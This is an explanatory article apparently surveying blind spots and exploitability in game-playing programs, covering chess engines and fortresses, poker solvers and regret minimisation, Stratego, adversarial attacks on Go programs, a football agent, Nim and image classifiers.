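The new Penrose Institute presented the puzzle as a clue to human consciousness. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) found the reasoning unconvincing. In zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, one member reported that Komodo recognised the draw immediately if two of the bishops were removed. Zahavy and colleagues found that a web version of Stockfish got the position right with one bishop but wrong with two. This suggests a simpler explanation for the engines' failure, since the extra bishops can't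 help Black but add to the material count and give the search more moves to examine.

A wrong score doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong move. Datta points out in *CHESS#1244* that an engine playing White will find the right moves and draw, even while it rates its position as lost. But in one of the variants that Zahavy and colleagues composed, the web version of Stockfish rated Black as winning even though White can force checkmate in five moves.

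### How Nakamura beat Rybka

Fortresses become dangerous for an engine when it plays on instead of taking the draw. In 2008, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in a game with three minutes per player. *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, by Copeland, describes how Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked. He then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces, which raised Rybka's evaluation of its own position, although rooks are almost useless in a blocked position.

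Rybka couldn't break through, and the fifty-move limit approached. Once its search reached the draw, which scored zero, it advanced a pawn to keep its apparently large advantage. This was a serious mistake. Nakamura eventually broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271.

This is very close to the Go attacks, because Nakamura knew what Rybka misjudged and steered the game towards it. Copeland, who watched these games live, recalls that players found such strategies by trial and error because the engine repeated its mistakes in game after game. However, Nakamura was one of the world's best blitz players, and Rybka was short of time when it lost. Zahavy and colleagues mention a more recent game in which Nakamura used similar tactics against a chess bot called Mittens, but that game was a draw.

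### Does a varied team do better?

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether several differently trained players would misjudge fewer positions than one. They trained a single network to act as ten AlphaZero players, with an extra input that selects the player. All ten were rewarded for winning, and nine were also rewarded for putting their pieces on different squares from the other players. Together they played as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

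Each player searched the puzzle separately, and a rule then chose one player's answer based on the estimated values. The table also shows how often at least one player was right, which is the highest score any such rule could reach. Each AlphaZero search used 100 million simulations, and Stockfish had 20 minutes per move.

| Puzzles | Ordinary AlphaZero | Team's win-only player | Team with selection rule | At least one player right | Stockfish 15 |
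|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hard multi-move puzzles | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| 53 fortresses and Penrose-type positions | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| 200 puzzles from a computer-chess forum | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |

The team beat ordinary AlphaZero on all three sets, but choosing among its players helped only on the forum puzzles. On the other two sets, the win-only player did as well as the whole team, so the improvement came from how that player was trained. The gain on the hard puzzles was fewer than two puzzles out of 15, based on one training run of each system.

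Training on the difficult positions had a much larger effect. In a smaller version of the experiment, ordinary AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the Penrose set. After the researchers started half its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the answers, it solved 96.2%. It also solved 88% of new variations on positions it had trained on. But when the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved only 12% of them. KataGo likewise learned to handle the kinds of rings it met in training but remained vulnerable to others.

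### Searching for contradictions

People composed or collected most of these puzzles. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found errors automatically, without knowing the true value of any position. They compared an engine's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the result of perfect play. Rotating the board can't change the result either if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. An engine that gives the two positions very different scores must be wrong about at least one.

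Researchers tested Leela with 400 search steps per position. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions, or about 180. Playing Leela's recommended move changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of 400,000 positions from real games. In one of those, the recommended move allowed a checkmating attack, and Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move was played.

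Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to enlarge the contradiction found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling, so random tests understate how many a deliberate search can find.

The evidence on Stockfish is weaker. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Stockfish too, but Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of this kind in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and concluded that the method doesn't yet find Stockfish's faults effectively. Results changed drastically with the settings and the choice of positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows why settings matter with a position that Stockfish scored as 6.37 pawns in Black's favour at depth 12 and as a forced checkmate for Black at depth 18. Both scores correctly favour Black,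 although they look very different.

A contradiction also doesn't show that an opponent could exploit it, because nobody had to reach the position by playing against the engine. The same applies to *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, in which Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made Go programs blunder by adding one or two pointless stones to a position. Their two-stone version adds one stone of each colour, but an opponent in a game controls only one colour and has to allow for the program's replies.

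### The engines of 2025 and 2026

Engines still misjudge fortresses, though apparently less than before. The Stockfish 18 release notes report that it detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, but give no solving rates. The Stockfish 19 release notes report a gain of up to 44 Elo points and don't mention fortresses. In the Top Chess Engine Championship match that ended in January 2025, two games between Stockfish and Leela finished in queen-against-rook fortresses. According to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Stockfish evaluated its position as winning for a while in one of them.

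Leela has improved too. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that switching from a convolutional network to a transformer of about the same size added more than 100 Elo points, and that versions with the new design won three events ahead of Stockfish. Stockfish still leads in the championship's longer matches. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal* lists Stockfish's 2025 win over Leela as 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws.

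Humans now struggle against chess engines even with a large head start. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that a version of Leela tuned for handicap chess beat Nakamura 14–2 in online blitz while starting each game without a knight. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that even players who start a rook ahead need near-perfect play to win. In Go, however, Kellin Pelrine gave a KataGo-based bot nine stones and still won.

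These results are good evidence that no winning trick is widely known among strong players, who would have had every reason to use one. They are much weaker evidence that no trick exists, because KataGo also routinely beat professionals before someone trained a program to look for its weaknesses.

### Why does chess seem less exploitable than Go?

Search probably explains part of the difference. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish examines over 500 million positions per second, and *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) treats searching 30 half-moves deep on one processor thread as practical for nearly a thousand positions. KataGo's last chance to escape the cyclic attack typically came about eight moves before the capture. A chess trap of that length would usually be well within Stockfish's search depth. Chess engines can also look up exact results in endgame tablebases,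 which have no equivalent in Go.

But a large search can still miss a winning move that the engine rates as unpromising. Rybka overlooked the winning pawn sacrifice at depth 30. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela, which uses the same kind of selective search as KataGo, on a composed puzzle with a forced checkmate. After 60 million positions, Leela still hadn't found the mate, because 92.5% of the search had gone into a tempting capture and only 7.4% into the check that starts the mate. So search explains Stockfish's resistance better than Leela's.

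The wide margin for a draw also protects chess engines, because a small misjudgement often leaves the result unchanged. Stockfish puts White ahead by only 0.28 pawns at the start of a game, far too little to win against good defence. To get more decisive games, Zahavy and colleagues had to start their matches from openings that strongly favoured one side. Go's usual komi includes half a point, which rules out draws, so any error that changes the result turns a win into a loss.

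The known blind spots also tend to lose a chess engine only half a point. An engine that misjudges a fortress usually has more material than its opponent, so it draws a game it had evaluated as winning. If chess is a draw under perfect play (a minimax value of 0), an opponent has to win to show that the engine is exploitable, as Nakamura did when Rybka avoided the draw. In Go, capturing a ring can gain more than a hundred points in one move, enough to make up for very poor play elsewhere.

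Zahavy and colleagues suggest another reason. In their experiment, more elaborate methods of choosing training opponents brought no substantial benefit over plain self-play or PSRO, possibly because chess is a transitive game, in which stronger players reliably beat weaker ones. This explanation is a guess, and all the players in the experiment were trained to play good chess.

Chess engines may also have faced fewer serious attacks. A post in the forum thread *Hi... I'm working on engine research* says that engine developers concentrate on gaining strength, though this is only one person's impression. None of the chess studies described here froze a full-strength engine and trained a weak opponent solely to beat it, which is how Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack. The draw margin is a good reason to expect such an attack to be harder in chess. But without that experiment, the absence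 of a known exploit is only weak evidence that the engines are hard to exploit, especially for Leela, whose training and search closely resemble KataGo's.

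## How close to unexploitable are poker and Stratego programs?

For some forms of poker, researchers can calculate how much a program would lose to a best response, which nobody can do for chess or Go. They have computed a strategy for one popular form whose exploitability (how far a best response can push its average result below the game's value) is almost zero. Larger forms of poker and the board game Stratego are too big for that calculation, so the evidence about programs for those games comes from attacks and matches.

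### Why hidden cards call for random play

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Players bet in up to four rounds. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. "Heads-up" means only two people play.

Suppose a player in the last round bets the size of the pot, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. An opponent who calls risks one pot to win two, so always calling is profitable if more than a third of these bets are bluffs, and always folding is better if fewer are. A third of the bets therefore have to be bluffs, and the player usually has to choose them at random, because the opponent could learn a fixed pattern.

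The value of a poker player's hand depends partly on how often the opponent bluffs. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that positions in such games have no well-defined value of their own. A chess position is worth the same however the players reached it, so a search can stop there and use an estimate. In poker, the estimate would have to account for which hands each player would have played the same way up to that point.

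### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs use methods based on regret. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing it. After T rounds it is

R_T(a) = Σ [v_t(a) − Σ π_t(b) v_t(b)],

where the outer sum runs over the rounds t, v_t(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and π_t(b) is the probability the player gave to action b. Regret matching then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, and ignores actions whose regret is negative.

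Here is one step for a player who starts by folding half the time:

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Value of the action | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Next probability | 0% | 17% | 83% |

The current strategy earns 0.5 on average, so each action's regret is its value minus 0.5. If the opponent then adapts so that folding is worth −1, calling 0 and raising −2, the new strategy earns −1.67. The total regrets become −0.83 for folding and 2.17 each for calling and raising, so in the third round the player calls half the time and raises the other half.

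*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) summarises the guarantee that, after T rounds, total regret is at most k√T for some constant k, so average regret is at most k/√T. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. The exploitabilities of these strategies add up to at most 2k/√T, so making this bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. As in fictitious play, the guarantee covers the average strategy, not the latest one.

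A complete poker strategy specifies what to do in every situation, and there are far too many such strategies to keep a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can distinguish. It weights them by how likely the deal and the opponent's play are to lead there, assuming the player is trying to get there. Low regret in every situation guarantees low regret for the whole strategy.

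This procedure corrects the kind of blind spot that self-play can miss in Go. If one player would misplay a situation, the second player's regret for not steering towards it grows until the second player starts doing so, and the first player then learns to handle it. But basic CFR has to go through the whole game and store numbers for every situation, which is impossible in Go.

A faster version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, so the player can return sooner to an action that did badly early. In the example, the player would fold 13% of the time in the third round instead of never. *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) reports that it converges more than ten times as fast.

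### Limit hold'em is essentially solved

In limit hold'em, all bets have a fixed size, which keeps the heads-up game to just under 10^14 decision points. Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that their program Cepheus had "essentially weakly solved" the game. Computing the strategy with CFR+ took more than 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes.

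Cepheus's exploitability is about one thousandth of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. In University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling explains "essentially" by saying that someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years still could not be 95% certain of being ahead. If results vary by around five big blinds from hand to hand, luck alone could account for an average gain of a thousandth of a big blind per hand over those roughly 61 million hands.

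"Weakly" means that the strategy secures the game's value from the first deal, but may not be correct in situations that its own play never produces. The guarantee holds against every opponent, including one trained only to beat Cepheus, so no attack like the one on KataGo can exist here.

### How bots came to lose more than a player who always folds

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. Until 2017, the best programs solved a much smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game.

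Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with an attack called local best response. The attacker knows how the bot would act with each of its possible hands, so after every action it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand. It then picks the most profitable action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If the pot is P and nobody has bet in this round, a bet of a is worth

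f P + (1 − f) [w(P + a) − (1 − w)a],

where f is the chance that the bot folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't. This is a crude attack, so its winnings are only a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

The table gives the attacker's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the last two columns, the attacker only checks or calls in the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 750.

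| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | Attacker can also bet the pot or all its chips | Attacker has 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in that year's main computer competition, where the top three finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. All three competition bots in the table can lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

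Bet sizes explain part of this. Suppose a bot has a strategy for answering pot-sized bets, and an opponent bets twice the pot. To keep bluffs from making money, the bot should call a pot-sized bet half the time but the larger bet only a third of the time. If it treats the larger bet as pot-sized, it calls half the time. An opponent who makes the larger bet only with an unbeatable hand then wins, on top of the existing pot, an average of one more pot instead of two-thirds of one.

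Full Cards shows the effect most clearly. It distinguishes every hand, but its strategy covers only two bet sizes, the pot and all its chips. An exact best response limited to those sizes wins 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the crude attack wins 2,403 with other sizes. If Full Cards instead treats each unfamiliar bet as one of the nearest sizes it covers, chosen at random, it still loses about 1,981.

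*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also attributes the competition bots' losses to bet translation, but Lisý and Bowling's results point mainly to the grouping of hands. Against Hyperborean, the attack won 4,789 using only bet sizes already in the bot's strategy, and slightly less when it could use other sizes as well. In the first case the bot had no bets to translate, so it lost because it played different hands as if they were the same.

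### DeepStack and Libratus solve the hand as it unfolds

DeepStack avoids translation by computing a new strategy each time it has to act, starting from the actual pot and cards (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). Solving the rest of the hand in isolation could make it easier to exploit, because the opponent may have arrived with different hands from those the program assumes. DeepStack therefore keeps track of how likely it is to hold each possible hand, and how much the opponent should be able to earn with each of theirs. Its new strategy must not let the opponent earn more than those amounts. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) had shown that re-solving part of a game from this kind of information need not make a strategy more exploitable.

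DeepStack can't search to the end of every hand, so it uses a neural network to estimate the value of play beyond the point where its search stops. The network receives the pot size, the public cards and the probability of every private hand for both players, and returns a value for each private hand. DeepStack's creators trained the network on 11 million randomly generated situations, including many that sensible players would never produce. Self-play gives KataGo far less training on such unlikely positions.

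If the network's error is below ε and each solution takes T rounds of CFR, the program's exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. In actual play, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes in its look-ahead so that it can act within five seconds, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

There is still good evidence that the version of DeepStack that played is hard to exploit. Local best response lost more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it under every setting, which shows that DeepStack lacks the flaws that made the older bots so easy to beat. It doesn't show that DeepStack is unexploitable, because this attack can miss weaknesses. Local best response lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Full Cards, while an exact best response limited to the same bet sizes won 90.

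DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin. Eleven of the players finished all 3,000 of their hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four heads-up poker specialists in January 2017. It followed a precomputed, simplified strategy early in each hand, then computed a new one for the later part that accounted for the opponent's actual bets. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it also made unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time.

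The specialists spent the match looking for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. Each night, the program selected sizes that they had used often and that were far from those already in its strategy, computed replies to them and added these to its strategy for the early rounds. This filled gaps in its own play rather than training it to exploit its opponents. Unlike KataGo's training on known rings, the repair used an equilibrium calculation, so it covered many ways the hand could continue after the new bet. Libratus could still respond badly to sizes that nobody had tried.

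### Why the guarantee ends at two players

Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee a non-negative return. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) nevertheless says that an equilibrium guarantees one against any opponent, and it lists Pluribus among the programs that approximate an equilibrium.

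Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails. But a player who follows the first equilibrium while the others follow the second loses two points every round. Choosing at random is also part of an equilibrium, but it loses one point per round on average if the other two always choose tails.

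With three or more players, one opponent's mistake can benefit another opponent at the equilibrium player's expense. Even an exact equilibrium strategy for six-player poker would therefore not guarantee a minimum level of average winnings, and Pluribus's record against professionals measures only how well it did against them.

### Stratego is too large to measure

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em, so DeepStack's method of tracking every possibility doesn't work in Stratego.

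DeepMind's DeepNash learns Stratego from self-play without search. During training, a penalty discourages it from straying from a reference strategy. In the idealised method, this penalty makes the two players' strategies settle down instead of cycling. The strategy they settle on becomes the next reference, and repeating the process leads to an equilibrium. DeepNash approximates each step with a neural network, so the convergence proof for the idealised method doesn't limit how exploitable the finished program is. Perolat and colleagues consider it intractable to compute a best response in Stratego.

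The researchers did find one way to exploit DeepNash's network. The network gave obvious blunders a small probability, so an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. A program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of blundering on each move has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. The researchers therefore removed actions with a probability below 3%. They also added hand-written checks against other mistakes people had noticed. These checks did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them, so self-play would not have shown that they were needed.

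DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in 2022 and reached third place. This was a weak test because most strong players had left the site and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

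Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, faced a harder test in 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer earned extra money for each win or draw and knew that the program would not adapt, and so had good reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. It repeatedly guesses what the hidden pieces are and plays out the consequences with its own network. A penalty keeps its final choice close to the network's original strategy. Without that penalty, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it reached without search. According to Sokota and colleagues, the search had begun to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

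The match is good evidence that one excellent player could not find a reliable exploit in 20 games, but it puts no upper limit on what a trained attacker could win. As far as anyone knows, nobody exploited KataGo's trouble with rings either until researchers trained an adversary. Ataraxos's code is public, so researchers could try a similar attack, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Can a program exploit weak players and stay safe?

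An equilibrium strategy protects a player but often gains little from an opponent's mistakes. A player can compromise by mixing equilibrium play with play that exploits those mistakes. Against the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time, always playing paper gains an average of 0.1 per round, but it would lose 1 per round if the opponent switched to always playing scissors. Playing the equilibrium 90% of the time and paper the other 10% reduces the average gain to 0.01 and the worst average loss to 0.1.

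Two recent programs try to do better by adapting to their opponents, using transformers to process each opponent's earlier hands. Both play Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards. AlphaExploitem trains against strong opponents, past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. Murgoci and colleagues report that it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from weak opponents, compared with 0.5 for a similar program that didn't use earlier hands or train against the flawed players. It did about as well against weak opponents it had not trained with as against those it had.

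*StratFormer* first learns to predict opponents' actions and then learns to exploit them. For an opponent with exploitability ε, the share of its training target that comes from equilibrium play is

0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

and the rest comes from the best response to that opponent. Against 12 flawed opponents, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did. Most of that came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. The average over the other 11 is only about 0.04.

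The program did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12 opponents, though two of those differences could be due to chance. The largest loss, 0.171, came against a player who called slightly too often. That player's exploitability was 0.23, so the formula made about 85% of the training target a best response, which was a large risk for a small possible gain.

Both papers also report how well their programs perform against equilibrium players. Murgoci and colleagues claim no loss of performance, while StratFormer earned 0.050 big blinds per hand less than an equilibrium player did in the same seat. But an equilibrium opponent is a lenient test, because it doesn't adjust to exploit mistakes.

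A stricter test would train an attacker against each finished program over many hands. Such an attacker could play badly at first, wait for the program to abandon safe play, and then exploit its new strategy. Murgoci and colleagues assume that flawed opponents don't adapt, so their hand-written training partners never use this tactic, though past versions of the program could adapt to it.

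## Are blind spots a product of self-play, or would any bounded learner have them?

The evidence points to a broader cause of blind spots than self-play, although most of the programs that have lost to trained attackers learned by playing themselves. A learner that sees only a small part of a game has to generalise to the rest, and it can do so badly whether its examples come from self-play or from human games. The network's design affects how large the resulting blind spots are.

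If network design is the main cause, a program with a different kind of network should judge rings correctly after the same training. If self-play causes the blind spots because copies of one program reach too narrow a range of positions, the same network should do better after learning from human games or from varied starting positions. If any learner with limited data and computation has blind spots, people and systems that never play games should have them too. These explanations could all be partly right.

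### A Go program without convolution

David Wu's explanation for KataGo's ring errors relies on convolution, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. A transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design first used for images, but kept its inputs, outputs and general training method. They trained the new network from scratch by self-play for 563 V100 GPU-days.

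At 65,536 visits, the system had an estimated rating of 3,974, about 100 points above the highest human rating on record. It won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website.

The original cyclic adversary had never played against this program, but it still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer* also includes a game in which Kellin Pelrine beat the program by building a ring by hand. The adversary's extra training took 409 V100-days, nearly three-quarters as much as training the transformer itself, but the attack shows that a strong program without convolution makes the same mistake.

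Sixteen layers might be too few to judge a ring that stretches across the board. If so, the program should do much better on small boards, but the adversary still won games on a 13-by-13 board. The program also misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board at 512 visits. A much deeper transformer might still avoid the error.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by self-play for comparison, and the adversary they had trained against the transformer beat it too. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger, so more self-play of the same kind did not help. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that the transformer was slightly more robust.

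### Mixed networks lose less often

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a larger benefit from combining convolutional and transformer designs. They trained two networks with ten blocks of layers each on the same million human games. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. Each network then played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

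The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games, and the mixed network lost 23.9%. The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would end up owning the stones in the ring. In a separate test on ladders, it predicted 80% of outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

Network design therefore seems to matter a good deal, although 720 games from only 24 positions are weaker evidence than 720 independent games. Also, nobody trained the adversary further against the mixed network, which is the step that exposed weaknesses in KataGo's repaired networks.

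### Human games don't remove the error

The same experiment is evidence that self-play is not the only cause. The convolutional network learned entirely from games between strong human players, but it still rated a doomed ring as safe. Large rings are rare in human games too, so human records may leave the same gap as self-play. This network was much smaller than KataGo, and some of its losses may have come from weak play rather than from misjudging the ring. But its poor predictions of who would own the ring suggest that misjudgement was a large part of why it lost.

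Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the root cause and suggested self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may stop exploring and settle on a method that fails on rings. This is plausible, but the network trained on human games made the same error, so the error can arise without self-play.

Varied starting positions seem to repair the weaknesses they cover. KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that ordinary self-play seldom reaches. Some come from the "flying knife" or "flying dagger", the corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo played against it. The transformer trained without these extra positions. In its first game against the professional Ryan Li, it fell behind in that sequence and lost. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, and the transformer won by four points.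 Two games are little evidence, but early versions of KataGo had the same weakness. However, the extra positions did not prevent KataGo's trouble with rings. Similarly, varied opponents did not protect league-trained agents in smaller games from new attackers.

### A football program that always sprints

The football program TiZero may have a weakness that comes directly from self-play. It controls ten players in a simulated match and trained for 45 days, using self-play and a series of hand-designed exercises. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) searched for situations that TiZero handles badly and compared it with 48 of its earlier versions and three simple built-in bots.

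Let V(A, B) be program A's average result against B from a given starting position, with 1 for scoring the next goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 if neither side scores within a short time. The search looked for positions with a large value of

V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

A large value means the reference program does better than TiZero would in its place. The researchers kept the positions with the largest values, moved the players and the ball slightly at random, and tested again.

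From random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference programs on average. But in about 90% of the positions the search found, a nominally weaker program did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders also let a slow-moving opponent walk past them and score.

TiZero's players always sprint, so its defenders probably had little practice against slow opponents in self-play. This explanation is plausible, but Samvelyan and colleagues did not test it by training a second team against slower opponents. Most of the errors come from positions that the researchers set up, and an opponent might not be able to create those positions in a match, though any opponent can choose to dribble slowly.

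### Nim: a simple rule that self-play doesn't find

Some blind spots persist even though the game has a short, exact solution. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A move takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the 1s in each column. A player who leaves an even count in every column can always win. Here are heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

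| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Two counts are odd, so the player to move can win. Taking the whole heap of nine leaves counts of 0, 2, 2 and 4.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. With five heaps, the value network learned to identify the winning side in about 90% of positions. Its accuracy was just over 60% with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing. The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training.

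Search did not always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The five-heap program's policy gave taking eight a probability of 97.4%, and the search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million playouts.

Nim is hard to learn because the winner depends on parity, which is whether a count is even or odd. Changing one binary digit reverses the answer. A player who can't see one of the heaps may therefore have no idea who is winning, whereas someone who sees most of a Go board can usually make a good guess. This means a network can improve at Go by learning rules that are partly right, but a partly right rule for parity may do no better than chance. Self-play makes parity harder to learn because the network trains on badly played games, in which the player with a winning position often loses and the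 position is labelled as lost.

Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that stored every position separately, to distinguish the network's limits from those of self-play. Trained with the same kind of self-play, the table found the best move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. So self-play had produced useful information that the network failed to generalise from. But the table was no better than the network at judging who was winning, so the network's limits explain only part of the difficulty.

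Another test gave each player separate heaps, so the best plan was to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. This shows that the training method worked, but the new game is so much easier that the result is weak evidence about parity in particular.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, because players must then take the remaining hundred counters one at a time. A program that memorises this one move is a champion even if it hasn't learned parity. Self-play doesn't reward it for learning more, and this gap is harmless as long as its opponents can't force it into other positions.

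*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that no network of one restricted type can play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. Networks of this type have a fixed number of layers, and each unit switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The weights and thresholds come from a fixed range, so a bounded number of active inputs is always enough to switch a unit on. Circuits built from such units can't compute parity for inputs of every length, and perfect Nim play requires computing parity.

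Ordinary networks can fall outside this proof, and Riis warns that it doesn't settle what they can learn. Extra information can also overcome the limit. If the previous position had only even counts, a network given both positions only has to identify which heap changed and restore the balance. In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million examples, a network given both positions learned to do this, while one given only the current position did badly.

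Nim and Go seem to show different kinds of failure. KataGo can learn to handle a particular kind of ring of stones once its developers add examples to its training, so lack of practice explains much of that error. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, but the program still failed because the rule for winning is hard for a network to learn.

### Image classifiers have blind spots without playing anything

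Image classifiers learn from fixed collections of labelled pictures, without self-play. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. An attacker can find these changes by searching for inputs that a fixed network gets wrong, much as an adversary searches for positions that KataGo misjudges.

Here too, it is unclear whether changing the network's design helps. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies in which vision transformers resist such attacks slightly better than convolutional networks, and several others that dispute this.

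*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) gives one theoretical reason why a model can be accurate without being robust. It analyses a simplified classification problem, illustrated here with example numbers. The correct label y is either 1 or −1. One feature of the input equals y 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each equal 0.03y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

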